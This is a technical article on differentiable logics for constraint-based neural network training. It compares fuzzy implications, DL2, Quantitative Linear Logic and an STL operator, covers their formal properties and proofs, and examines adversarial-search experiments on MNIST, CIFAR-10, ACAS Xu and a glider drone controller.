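| Sigmoidal Reichenbach, s = 9 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1.62 | 0.83 | 2.19 |
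| c^a | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.16 |

At q = 0.4 the specification holds, but only DL2 gives a penalty of 0. Reichenbach's penalty is hardly lower than at q = 0.7, where the controller violates the specification. If b and t stay the same, Reichenbach's penalty reaches 0 only at q = 0, while Goguen's reaches 0 at q = 0.136.

The remaining gradient can do harm in two ways. On an empty road, it pushes the controller to brake even though the specification does not require braking. If the image contains a pedestrian whom the network has narrowly failed to detect, most of these implications push the score further from the threshold.

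The unwanted penalty comes from calculating "not A" as 1 − a. An engineer can avoid it by moving the "not" inwards, as DL2 does, and scoring the comparison q < 0.5 directly. That comparison has truth degree 1 at q = 0.4, so the penalty is 0. But at q = 0.7 the product logic gives a penalty of 0.095, which falls at a rate of 0.40 for lowering q, 0.07 for extra braking and 0.18 for less throttle, so the gradient is again largest for the pedestrian score. Whether training erases the detection depends on how the engineer negates the premise, and a fuzzy logic can behave like DL2 in this respect.

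### What the early experiments found

Van Krieken and colleagues compared the implications on MNIST, again with few labels. The network also learned to judge whether two images show the same digit, and three groups of rules connected this judgement with the digits:

- If two images both show a zero, they show the same digit, and likewise for the other digits.
- If two images show the same digit and the first is a zero, the second is a zero, and likewise for the other digits.
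- If the first image shows the same digit as the second, the second shows the same digit as the first.

The researchers used Yager's "and" with p = 2 inside the rules and the logarithm of the product to join all instances. Without rules, the network classified 95.0% of the test images correctly. They also recorded how much of the gradient went to conclusions rather than premises, and compared the updates with the hidden labels. An update counted as correct if it raised a conclusion that was true or lowered a premise that was false.

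| Implication | Correct classifications (%) | Gradient on conclusions (%) | Correct for conclusions (%) | Correct for premises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene–Dienes | 96.1 | 10 | 88 | 97 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0 | 50 | 3 | 97 |
| Reichenbach | 96.9 | 8 | 85 | 99 |
| Gödel | 90.6 | 100 | 7 | – |
| Goguen | 94.0 | 86 | 1 | 97 |

The sigmoidal Reichenbach implication with s = 9 had the highest accuracy, 97.3%. Its lead over Łukasiewicz is small given that accuracy without rules varied by about 0.2 points between runs in the researchers' longer study.

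Van Krieken and colleagues base their main claim, that training needs to lower premises, on a comparison of Gödel and Łukasiewicz. Both have the same derivative for the conclusion, but only Łukasiewicz lowers the premise, and it scored 6.4 points higher. The logarithm weakens this comparison because it divides each derivative by the rule's truth degree. At a = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the conclusion's derivative becomes 1/0.01 = 100 under Gödel and 1/0.91 = 1.1 under Łukasiewicz. Only 7% of Gödel's gradient went to conclusions that were true, so very large wrong updates could also explain its poor result.

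The 97% figures for premises are not clearly better than chance, because most premises are false and lowering them at random is usually correct. In the longer study, van Krieken and colleagues calculate that a figure must be above 99% to be clearly better.

Another test gives more direct evidence that lowering premises can help. The rules in the first group mention digits only in their premises, so they can directly change the network's digit predictions only by lowering premises. The network reached 95.6% when trained with this group alone and the sigmoidal implication, compared with 95.0% without rules. The gain is small, and part of it may come from better predictions of which images match.

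The longer study repeated the comparison with all operators taken from the same logic, and found that an (S,N)-implication is not always the better choice. In the product logic, Reichenbach reached 96.5% and Goguen 94.8%, against 95.2% without rules. Łukasiewicz fell to 94.9%, probably because its "and" now also joined all the instances and lost its gradient. With Yager and p = 2, the (S,N)-implication reached only 77.7%, while the R-implication reached 95.0%.

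Flinkow and colleagues ranked the implications differently in a 2023 study. They used rules such as "if the probability of 'car' is at least 0.1, 'truck' must be at least as probable as 'dog'". They joined the rules with the product "and" in every fuzzy logic and tried 15 values of λ for each implication. On CIFAR-10, the baseline network met the rules on 48.65% of test images. Reichenbach raised this to 80.51% without reducing classification accuracy. Gödel reached 81.56% and Goguen 88.67%, but Goguen reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, Gödel reduced accuracy from 77.55% to 63.46%, while Reichenbach reduced it by less than 1 percentage point.

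On CIFAR-10, the network trained with a modified Reichenbach implication, √(1 − a² + a²c²), met the rules most often, at 90.74%, compared with 52.21% for DL2. Its accuracy was 78.31%, compared with 79.06% for the network trained without the rules. Flinkow and colleagues caution that a poorly chosen λ can make a weak implication look better than a strong one. The rule percentages also count a rule as met when its premise is false, so they include images on which the network gave "car" a probability below 0.1.

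## Can one logic keep both the laws of logic and useful gradients?

A logic can keep only some of the laws. If its "and" rewards progress on every requirement, then either repeating a requirement or regrouping the requirements must change the penalty. Repetition changes it in DL2, the product logic and the newer Quantitative Linear Logic, while regrouping changes it in an operator for Signal Temporal Logic.

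### Equivalent specifications that train differently

An "and" is idempotent if "P and P" always has the same value as P. The Gödel minimum is idempotent, but repeating a requirement doubles its penalty in DL2 and lowers its truth degree in the product logic. Long specifications can easily contain repeated requirements, for instance when an engineer merges two documents that both include the throttle limit.

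The table shows what happens if the controller's conclusion lists "t ≤ 0.1" twice, with b = 0.6 and t = 0.3 as before. Each cell gives the value for one copy, then for two. The last two columns show how fast the penalty falls.

| Logic | Penalty of the conclusion | Per unit of extra braking | Per unit of throttle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 → 0 | 1.25 → 1.25 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.22 → 0.16 | 1.20 → 1.73 |
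| Product | 0.57 → 0.79 | 0.41 → 0.20 | 1.07 → 1.07 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.64 → 1 | 0.82 → 0 | 1.25 → 0 |
| DL2 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 |

The repetition doubles the gradient on the throttle in DL2 and halves the gradient on braking in the product logic. In Łukasiewicz logic the gradient becomes zero, because the three truth degrees 0.857, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to less than 2.

Gödel's minimum is the only idempotent t-norm. If a ≤ b, any t-norm T satisfies T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a. Idempotence means T(a, a) = a, so T(a, b) must also equal a, the smaller of the two.

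The Gödel logic breaks a different law, contraposition, by which "if P then Q" means the same as "if not Q then not P". For the controller, the second version is "if b ≥ 0.8 and t ≤ 0.1 do not both hold, then q ≥ 0.5 does not hold". When the truth degree of "not A" is computed as 1 − a, the premise of this version has truth degree 0.5 and its conclusion 0. The Gödel implication therefore gives it a penalty of 1, compared with 0.5 for the original. The second version also has no gradient, because the Gödel implication passes gradient only to the conclusion, and the truth degree of q ≥ 0.5 is flat at q = 0.7. Łukasiewicz gives both versions the same penalty, 0.643, and the same gradient.

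### Scoring a logic by its tautologies

A tautology is a formula that is true whether its parts are true or false, such as "A or not A". *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) proposed a score, called consistency, for how well a fuzzy logic preserves tautologies. It is the average truth degree of a tautology when each of its basic statements ranges evenly over all values from 0 to 1. A logic that preserves the tautology scores 1.

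Take "if A then A" with the Reichenbach implication, 1 − a + ac. Premise and conclusion are the same here, so the truth degree is 1 − a + a². It equals 1 at both ends of the scale but drops to 0.75 at a = 0.5. The average is

∫₀¹ (1 − a + a²) da = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

For a → a, the Kleene–Dienes implication gives max(1 − a, a), which averages 0.75. Every R-implication gives 1, because it is fully true whenever the premise is no truer than the conclusion.

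Medina Grespan and colleagues calculated the score for the axioms of a standard proof system and for laws from *Principia Mathematica*. These are some of their results, with the "and" and "or" of the matching logic:

| Law | Łukasiewicz | Goguen | Reichenbach | Kleene–Dienes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If P, then if Q then P | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| P or not P | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Not (P and Q) equals (not P) or (not Q) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
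| P equals P and P | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The last row does not isolate the effect of repetition. Kleene–Dienes is paired with the Gödel minimum, which repetition does not affect, yet the result is only 0.75. The shortfall comes entirely from the implication, which also gives "if P then P" a value of 0.75.

Flinkow and colleagues' 2024 comparison applied the measure to more implications. Averaged over a set of tautologies, Łukasiewicz scored 0.93, sigmoidal Reichenbach 0.92, Goguen 0.87, Reichenbach 0.79, Yager and Kleene–Dienes 0.75 each, and Gödel 0.60. The Gödel implication does badly on laws that involve "not", such as contraposition, where it averages 7/12, or 0.58. Sigmoidal Reichenbach's high score is less impressive than it looks, because its S-shaped curve raises truth degrees that are already above one half. With s = 9, it turns 0.75 into 0.91.

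DL2 has no consistency score because its penalties have no upper limit, so they can't be averaged uniformly, and because it has no rule for "not". It does preserve every tautology in the sense that its penalty is 0 whenever a formula holds. This does not guarantee that it treats equivalent specifications equally, as the repeated throttle limit shows.

A perfect score can also coincide with a useless gradient. Medina Grespan and colleagues show that in the product logic with the Reichenbach implication, the statement that a conjunction of n parts equals itself has the score

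1 − 2/2ⁿ + 3/3ⁿ − 2/4ⁿ + 1/5ⁿ.

The score is 0.70 for one part and 0.998 for ten, which they take as reassurance that large datasets are self-consistent. It approaches 1 because a product of many random truth degrees is almost 0, and an implication with a false premise counts as true. These tiny products also produce hardly any gradient for training unless the engineer takes the logarithm.

### Consistency did not predict the best training results

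Medina Grespan and colleagues then trained networks with the same logics. One network learned to recognise MNIST digits from labelled images. A second had to predict the last digit of the sum of the digits in two images, and a third the last digit of their product. These two learned only from rules such as "if the first image shows a 7 and the second a 5, the sum ends in 2", applied to 5,000 unlabelled pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

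| Implication | Digits, 1,000 labels | Sums and products, 1,000 labels | Digits, 25,000 labels | Sums and products, 25,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 95.8 | 75.9 | 99.1 | 82.3 |
| Goguen | 96.3 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Reichenbach | 95.1 | 76.9 | 99.0 | 90.1 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 95.0 | 87.3 | 97.7 | 91.5 |

Łukasiewicz had the best consistency but did worst on sums and products. The product logic with Goguen's implication did best overall. Kleene–Dienes had the lowest consistency of the four but came close to Goguen on sums and products.

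Two of the rows describe modified methods. The Łukasiewicz "and" gave almost no gradient at the start of training, so the researchers replaced it with the plain sum of the truth degrees. The Gödel logic was unstable by itself, so they began its training with the product logic. Where results varied widely, they ran extra trials and averaged the best three.

The researchers also tried training the digit network alone, using its answers to label the pairs, and training the other two networks on those labels. With 25,000 labels and the product logic, this raised accuracy on sums and products from 91.8% to 93.0%, although the rules no longer appeared in the loss. This method works only because the digits determine the sums and products.

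In the other task, text chunking, a network divides sentences into phrases. The rules forbid impossible sequences, such as the start of a noun phrase followed by the continuation of a verb phrase. With a tenth of the training data and no rules, the product logic reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.46 out of 100. Łukasiewicz reached 76.50 and Gödel 70.29. Adding the rules raised the scores by 0.25 to 0.68 points. Most of the gap between the logics therefore came from how they combined the labelled examples, where the logarithm of the product is ordinary cross-entropy, so the gap is weak evidence of how well each logic enforces a specification.

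### Why the laws conflict with the gradients

A more basic conflict is that no formula for "and" can be idempotent, associative (grouping makes no difference) and shadow-lifting (improving one part improves the whole) at once, as Varnai and Dimarogonas point out in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*.

The argument compares the lists (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε), for a small ε. If "and" is associative and idempotent, equal neighbouring values merge, so both lists reduce to (1, 1 + ε) and get the same score. But shadow-lifting requires the second list to score higher, because it has two improved values instead of one.

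Derivatives give a short proof. Let f(x, y) be the value of "x and y", and suppose it is differentiable where both parts equal c. Associativity and idempotence give

f(x, f(x, y)) = f(f(x, x), y) = f(x, y).

Let d be the derivative of f with respect to y at x = y = c. Since f(c, c) = c, differentiating the left side gives d × d, and differentiating the right side gives d. So d is 0 or 1, and shadow-lifting excludes 0. The same reasoning gives a derivative of 1 with respect to x. The two derivatives therefore add up to 2, but f(x, x) = x requires them to add up to 1.

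The contradiction requires all three conditions. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues leave out idempotence and present associativity and shadow-lifting as incompatible by themselves. DL2's sum has both properties, since addition is associative and the sum's derivative with respect to each part is 1. The omission may have arisen because Varnai and Dimarogonas had already assumed idempotence when they stated the result as a remark about associativity.

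Each logic therefore lacks at least one of the three properties. Gödel lacks shadow-lifting, and DL2 and the product logic lack idempotence. Łukasiewicz and Yager with a finite p lack both and have only associativity.

### An operator that gives up associativity

Varnai and Dimarogonas kept idempotence and shadow-lifting. In their operator for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), each part has a positive value if it holds and a negative value if it fails, and the size of the value is the margin. The comparison r ≤ s has the value s − r. For parts with values a₁ to aₙ, let m be the smallest value and let rᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m. The value of the whole "and" is then

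- m × Σ e^((1+ν)rᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ) if m is negative,
- Σ aᵢe^(−νrᵢ) / Σ e^(−νrᵢ) if m is positive,
- 0 if m is 0.

The formula for positive m is a weighted average that gives the worst part the most weight. The formula for negative m is similar but keeps the result negative, so a violation still registers even when another part is strongly satisfied. The parameter ν controls how closely the operator approximates the minimum.

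The controller's braking and throttle both have the value −0.2, so the "and" is also −0.2, and its derivative with respect to each value is 1/2. If the throttle's value improves to −0.1, the "and" rises to −0.186 with ν = 3, while the minimum would stay at −0.2.

Because of idempotence, repeating a constraint does not change the score here, but it does change the gradient. If the specification lists braking once and the throttle limit twice, the score is still −0.2, but each of the three entries has a derivative of 1/3, so the throttle receives two thirds of the gradient. Because this "and" is not associative, brackets also affect what the network learns. Writing the specification as "braking and (throttle and throttle)" restores the equal split, since the inner "and" reduces to a single value.

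Another drawback of the operator is that improving one part can lower the score. If braking stays at −0.2 and ν = 3, the score is highest when the throttle's value is about −0.126. When the throttle is only 0.05 above its limit (a value of −0.05), the derivative is 0.97 for braking but −0.09 for the throttle, so training pushes the controller to accelerate slightly more while it learns to brake. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any operator with all the properties they wanted must behave this way. One of those properties is scale invariance, which means that doubling all values doubles the score. Together with their smoothness condition, it forces the score back to the worst part's value as the other parts improve without limit. The derivative they print for this case omits a term and is positive everywhere.

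They tested the operator on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions repeatedly. In successful runs, it satisfied the task 20–25% faster than the minimum did. But without initial guidance towards the right route, it found a feasible solution in 60% of 25 runs, compared with 84% for the minimum. With weak or strong guidance, both succeeded every time. The learning algorithm tried random variations of a controller instead of using gradient descent, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about training networks.

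### Quantitative Linear Logic gives up idempotence

Flinkow and colleagues chose to keep associativity in Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which they introduced in 2026. Its penalties run from −∞ for completely true to +∞ for completely false. For two penalties a and b, the main connectives are

- **"A and B":** (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- **"A or B":** −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

Machine-learning engineers know these functions as log-sum-exp, a smooth substitute for the maximum. The parameter p, called hardness, must be positive. As p grows, the "and" approaches the larger penalty and the "or" approaches the smaller one, as in the Gödel logic.

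Suppose the controller's throttle has dropped to 0.2, so braking misses its limit by 0.2 and the throttle misses its limit by 0.1. With these shortfalls as penalties, QLL gives the following results. The derivatives are of the "and".

| p | "And" | Derivative for braking | Derivative for throttle | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.525 | 0.475 | −0.544 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.069 |
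| 100 | 0.200 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.100 |

The derivatives of the "and" are e^(pa) and e^(pb), each divided by their sum. They are always positive and add up to 1, so the total gradient cannot vanish. The gradient for a single part can still become negligible, as it does for the throttle at p = 100. The derivatives also depend on the units of the penalties, so expressing all penalties in percent has the same effect on them as multiplying p by 100.

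Repeating a requirement adds a constant to its penalty:

(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pa)) = a + (log 2)/p

At p = 10 the constant is 0.069, whatever the value of a, so "P and P" has a different penalty from P but the same gradient. Repeating a constraint inside a longer "and" still increases its share of the gradient. If braking and throttle have equal violations and the throttle limit appears twice, the throttle receives two thirds of the gradient, as in the STL operator.

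The constant also means that the sign of a penalty does not always show correctly whether a requirement holds. With p = 1, the "or" in the table is −0.544 although neither limit holds. If two requirements each hold with a margin of 0.05, their penalties are −0.05, but their "and" at p = 10 is 0.019 even though both hold. A larger p reduces this error but concentrates the gradient on the worst part.

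QLL takes its structure from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats statements as resources that a proof may not freely copy or discard, so "P and P" can differ from P. It has two kinds of "and", one of which is plain addition in QLL, as in DL2. For finite numbers, the matching "or" is the same sum, so addition alone cannot distinguish this "and" from its "or". "Not A" is −a, and "if A then B" is b − a. Contraposition holds exactly, because "if not B then not A" is (−a) − (−b), which also equals b − a. The implication's derivatives with respect to the premise and conclusion have the same size, so training weakens the premise as strongly as it improves the conclusion.

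A logic with numerical truth values must treat them as resources, which can't be copied freely, if its "and" is associative and has shadow-lifting. This follows from the argument about derivatives. Flinkow and colleagues make the claim for any logic with numerical truth values, but the Gödel logic is a counterexample. Its "and" is the minimum, so "A and A" has the same value as A.

Capucci and colleagues chose this form for the connectives because they wanted a proof system with cut elimination, which lets a logician rewrite any proof that uses an intermediate result as a direct proof. They use an equivalent scale from 0 to infinity, on which addition becomes multiplication and log-sum-exp becomes (a^p + b^p)^(1/p), Yager's formula without the cap at 1. Cut elimination requires multiplication to distribute over the other connectives, and it does distribute over these power sums. On the original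 scale, this means that adding 0.3 to both parts of an "and" adds 0.3 to the whole. However, "and" does not always distribute over "or", so QLL gives up this law as well as idempotence.

### What the Coq and Rocq formalisations established

Ślusarz and colleagues' *Logic of Differentiable Logics* provides a common language for comparing these systems. An engineer writes a specification once, using numbers, vectors, networks, comparisons and connectives, and each logic supplies its own function for turning it into a number. Affeldt and colleagues encoded a version of this language without quantifiers in Coq in 2024. Its type system rejects malformed formulas, including any use of "not" as an operation on DL2 penalties. Their results for "and" and for soundness are:

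| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Sound | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes, without "not" | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes, without "not" | yes |

A logic is sound here if every formula with the value for "true" is true and every formula with the value for "false" is false. Łukasiewicz and Yager are not sound because their "or" can reach 1 when neither part holds. The soundness result for STL was new, and it depends on leaving out "not". With "not" included, the true statement 3 = 3 has the value 0, and its negation has the value −0, which is also 0. If 0 counts as true, both statements count as true.

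The work exposed three errors in earlier proofs. Ślusarz and colleagues had claimed, by analogy with other fuzzy logics, that the Yager logic was sound, and had assumed without proof that their comparison rule always returns a number between 0 and 1. Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof of shadow-lifting covered only one of the operator's two non-trivial cases and did not mention L'Hôpital's rule, the theorem about limits of fractions that the argument needs.

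Affeldt and colleagues describe the missing case as the one for negative values, but the calculation in the 2020 paper uses the formula for negative values. Their Coq definition, as printed, tests shadow-lifting only at positive values, even though negative values represent violations. The handwritten calculation covers negative values. A proof assistant guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a reader still has to check that those definitions match the logic used in training.

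In an extended Rocq formalisation in 2026, Affeldt and colleagues examined which logics form a residuated lattice, a standard algebraic structure for logics that restrict copying. It requires a minimum and a maximum, an associative "and" with a neutral element, and the R-implication built from that "and". All four fuzzy logics form one. DL2 does too, but only after the researchers added a minimum, a maximum and an R-implication. DL2's training penalty uses "(not A) or B" instead of the R-implication, so the algebraic result does not cover the "if … then" used in training.

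They also gave DL2 a sound sequent calculus, a set of rules for deriving one statement from others. Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product already had such calculi, but whether Yager can have one remains an open question. The STL operator with a finite ν failed the algebraic test because it is not associative, and the researchers think it is unlikely to have such a calculus. As ν goes to infinity, the operator becomes the minimum, which passes the test and has a sound calculus but loses shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues suggest using a finite ν for training and an infinite ν for logical reasoning. A proof about the minimum then does not apply exactly to the score that training improved with ν = 3.

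## How is a network trained on a property that must hold for every nearby input?

Training alternates between searching the permitted inputs for one that violates the specification and using gradient descent to change the weights so that the penalty at that input falls. The choice of logic affects both steps, because the search usually follows the gradient of the same penalty. Where the penalty is flat, the search can miss violations, and the network learns nothing from those it misses.

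### DL2's training algorithm

Suppose the driving controller has to obey its specification φ for every image z that differs from a given camera image x by at most ε in each pixel. Fischer and colleagues look for weights with which as few images x as possible have a counterexample. They split this task between an adversary, which looks for counterexamples while the weights stay fixed, and an optimiser, which improves the weights while the counterexamples stay fixed:

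- **Adversary:** find the permitted z that minimises L(not φ).
- **Optimiser:** find the weights that minimise the average of L(φ) at these inputs.

The adversary's formula works because L(not φ) is 0 exactly when φ fails. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Separate the limits on z from the rest of the specification.
2. Draw a batch of training inputs.
3. For each input x in the batch, search the permitted region with projected gradient descent (PGD) for a z that makes L(not φ) as small as possible.
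4. Compute L(φ) at the inputs found and take one gradient step on the weights.
5. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

Each PGD step changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers L(not φ). Projection then moves the result to the nearest permitted image. With ε = 0.3, for instance, a pixel that starts at 0.9 may take values from 0.6 to 1. If a step raises it to 1.04, projection sets it back to 1.

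Adding the distance limit to the penalty instead would cause the imbalance between terms mentioned earlier. Take the requirement that the raw score of the correct class stays above δ. The adversary would then minimise

max(largest pixel change − ε, 0) + max(score − δ, 0).

If the score is 12 and δ is 0, the second term can fall by 12. Leaving the region raises the distance term by at most 0.7, since no pixel can change by more than 1. The search therefore tends to leave the region and return an image to which the specification doesn't apply. The distance term also depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient corrects one pixel at a time. Projection avoids both problems, but it needs a region with a simple shape, such as a line segment or a ball.

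The average penalty is only a substitute for the number of images with a counterexample, because ten images with a penalty of 0.1 each add as much to it as one image with a penalty of 1.

### Why "for every" is not one long "and"

Fuzzy logics express "for every" as a long "and" with one term for each input. This works for a batch of training images, but a neighbourhood contains too many images. Even if each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image could take only two values, the neighbourhood would contain about 10^236 images.

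A random sample of nearby inputs isn't enough, because it can miss rare violations. If one nearby image in a million violates the specification, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing no violations. The value of the "and" over the sampled inputs would also depend on how many were sampled.

In the Gödel logic, the penalty for a neighbourhood is the largest penalty of any input in it. A search for the worst input estimates this same value, so experiments that use such a search combine nearby inputs as the Gödel logic would, whichever logic they use inside the specification.

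Flinkow and colleagues point out that DL2 can't freely mix "for every" with "there exists" because it leaves "for every" to the search, whereas the language of Ślusarz and colleagues can mix the two freely.

### Searches that start on flat ground

A search can either minimise the penalty of the negated specification, as in DL2, or maximise the penalty of the specification itself. The two methods behave differently when the starting image satisfies the specification.

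Suppose the controller returns q = 0.7, b = 0.9 and t = 0.05, so both limits hold. DL2's penalty for the specification is 0.2 × (0 + 0) = 0, and it stays at 0 under small changes in the outputs, so a search that maximises it has no gradient to follow. The penalty of the negation is the product of the two margins, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Minimising it lowers b at a rate of 0.05 and raises t at a rate of 0.1, so the search changes the throttle faster, which is closer to its limit.

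Fuzzy penalties have the same flat region, because the comparison rule ignores the margin of any comparison that holds.

Minimising the negation also has a drawback, because L(not φ) is 0 as soon as the specification fails. The search can therefore stop at b = 0.79 even though a nearby image might give b = 0.1. The difference L(φ) − L(not φ) would avoid both problems, because it is positive for violations and negative otherwise. For the single constraint b ≥ 0.8, the difference is 0.8 − b. QLL and the STL operator already use signed scores of this kind.

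Flinkow and colleagues give the maximising version in all three of their later papers (the 2024 comparison, the 2025 framework and the 2026 work on QLL). In 2026 they acknowledge that the gradients of DL2 and the fuzzy logics vanish once a constraint holds, although the search still needs them. They also searched each network for violations twice, once with the penalty it was trained with and once with QLL's. The next table gives their results for MNIST with ε = 0.2, as the percentage of test images for which the property held, meaning that the correct class kept the highest score.

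| Trained with | Random nearby images | Search with own penalty | Search with QLL's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 94.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 |

The search found violations for 99.7% of the images with QLL's penalty but only 5.3% with the Gödel penalty, hardly more than the 4.7% found with random images.

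The weak search also explains why the four fuzzy logics made so little difference to the networks. If the search returns an input at which the specification holds, the penalty and its gradient are 0, so the specification has no effect on the update. In another of the 2026 experiments, networks learned to read photographs of dice, and the specification was that they never report two opposite faces at once. Networks trained with the Łukasiewicz logic had the same average accuracy as those trained without a logic, 83.8%, and the same spread over five runs. A formal verifier also gave identical results for both groups, so the penalty had apparently never changed a weight.

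None of the three papers reports results for DL2 with the search that Fischer and colleagues proposed. Part of DL2's disadvantage against QLL may therefore come from the search, not from DL2's rules for "and" and "or".

One result from 2024 doesn't fit the printed formula. A network trained with the fuzzy comparison rule satisfied the robustness property at a random neighbour of every MNIST test image, yet the search that Flinkow and colleagues ran found violations for 6.53% of the images. Even if 0.03% of random neighbours were violations, 70 random starts without a gradient would find one for only about 2% of the images. Something besides the random starts probably guided the search.

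### Step sizes and random restarts

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which is easy to get wrong. With ε = 0.4, twenty steps of 0.01 change a pixel by at most 0.2, half the permitted amount, while very large steps can repeatedly overshoot a violation. Auto-PGD, which Flinkow and colleagues use in all three papers, adjusts the step size based on how the search is progressing, so the engineer only has to choose the number of steps, although adjusting the step size does not help where the gradient is zero.

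Random restarts can help there, because each begins at a different point in the region. If a share r of the region violates the specification, at least one of k starts lands on a violation with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. For r = 5%, this is about 10% with 2 starts and 98% with 80. For r = 0.01%, it is less than 1% with 80 starts. Restarts therefore become less useful as training makes violations rarer.

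The number of restarts varied widely between the experiments. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues used 3 to 70 restarts with 20 to 40 steps each, and doubled the number of steps for the final test. In 2025 they used 30 restarts of 20 steps on MNIST, or 600 steps per batch. In 2026 they used only 2 restarts of 20 steps. Having so few restarts hurts QLL much less than DL2 and the fuzzy logics, because QLL's gradient doesn't vanish at satisfied inputs.

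### Balancing the two losses

The weight λ on the penalty can decide which logic appears better. In the earlier example with the prediction loss (b − 0.6)², λ = 0.4 was just enough for training to reach b = 0.8. If a second logic's penalty is exactly half the braking shortfall, the same λ gives only b = 0.7, so the second logic appears to fail, but doubling λ for that logic brings it to b = 0.8 as well.

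In their 2023 study, Flinkow and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, trying values from a fixed list. They later concluded that this was slow and unlikely to find the best values, which had made the comparison less fair. From 2024 they used GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training so that both losses improve at similar rates. GradNorm has a setting of its own, which they list among the many choices that make it hard to name a single best logic.

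For the 2026 experiments, they set the weight directly from the lengths of the two gradients:

λ = 0.5 × (length of the prediction gradient) / (length of the penalty gradient)

If the prediction gradient has length 2, a penalty gradient of length 0.01 gets λ = 100 and one of length 10 gets λ = 0.1. Both then contribute a gradient of length 1, so producing larger numbers doesn't by itself give a logic more influence on training. The paper states that λ lies between 0 and 1, but this formula doesn't ensure that.

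The rule removes differences in scale, but QLL's penalty still has a gradient when the specification holds. It therefore keeps half as much influence as the prediction loss and continues to widen the margin, while DL2's penalty has no influence once the search stops finding violations. QLL's better results may partly come from this continued widening.

### Three measures of success

After training, Flinkow and colleagues test the network in three ways. Each measure is the share of test inputs that pass a check:

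| Measure | Check for each test input x |
|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | The network gives x the correct label |
| Constraint accuracy | The specification holds at a random input from the region around x |
| Constraint security | The specification holds at the input that the search returned for x |

If the network predicts a number instead of a label, the root mean squared error (RMSE) replaces prediction accuracy. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and correct values.

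A working search should find violations at least as often as random sampling, so constraint security should not be clearly higher than constraint accuracy. In the 2024 comparison, however, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the Gödel logic had a constraint accuracy of 65.08% and a constraint security of 86.08%. The specification contained rules such as "if the probability of 'cat' is at least 0.1, 'dog' must be at least as probable as 'frog'".

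A likely explanation is that the fuzzy penalty led the search to inputs that aren't counterexamples. For the driving controller, the Gödel penalty is 0.50 at q = 0.7, b = 0.6 and t = 0.3, where the specification fails. The penalty is higher, 0.56, at q = 0.4, b = 0.6 and t = 0.35, even though the specification holds there because its premise is false. A search that maximises the penalty therefore selects the second image over the first, and checking the property on that image finds no violation.

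The reported figures would be slightly optimistic even if the search missed no violations, because of how Flinkow and colleagues selected results in the 2024 comparison. They chose the epoch from the last tenth of training that had the highest product of prediction accuracy and constraint security, both measured on the test set.

### From balls to boxes

A ball sets the same limit on how much each input can change, which suits pixels but not measurements such as speeds and angles. The 2025 framework therefore accepts boxes, which have separate lower and upper limits for each input. A box can surround a single data point or describe a situation independently of the data.

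The framework handles specifications of the form "if P holds for the input, then Q holds for the output". It turns P into a region to search and uses a differentiable logic only for Q. An "and" in P gives the overlap of two regions, and an "or" gives their union. The union is often not a box, so a search may have to treat its parts separately. P can constrain only the input, so the driving controller's premise, q ≥ 0.5, has to stay in Q.

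One ACAS Xu property covers intruders that are at least 55,947.691 feet away and fly no faster than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second. These limits and the normal ranges of the two angles define the box. For inputs in the box, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which marks the worst advisory. The logic translates this requirement as an "or" of four comparisons. The paper mistakenly lists 60 as a lower limit, which would select faster intruders instead.

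Flinkow and colleagues first tested the framework on MNIST, requiring that no output change by more than 0.05 when pixels changed by up to 0.3. Constraint security rose from 0.49% without a logic to 92.38% with DL2 and 92.18% with the fuzzy comparison rule. Prediction accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96% with DL2 and to 86.27% with the fuzzy rule.

### The glider drone

The second test used a controller for a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The drone should descend along the line y = −x, and it steers by shifting its centre of mass. The network receives two velocities, the pitch angle, its rate of change and two position coordinates. Its output is a position for the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193, and higher values pitch the drone down.

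Flinkow and colleagues trained separate networks for four properties. Each search used 80 restarts of 50 steps. Every network trained with a logic reached 100% constraint accuracy. The table gives constraint security in percent.

| Property | No logic | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: output at least 0.187 | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 |
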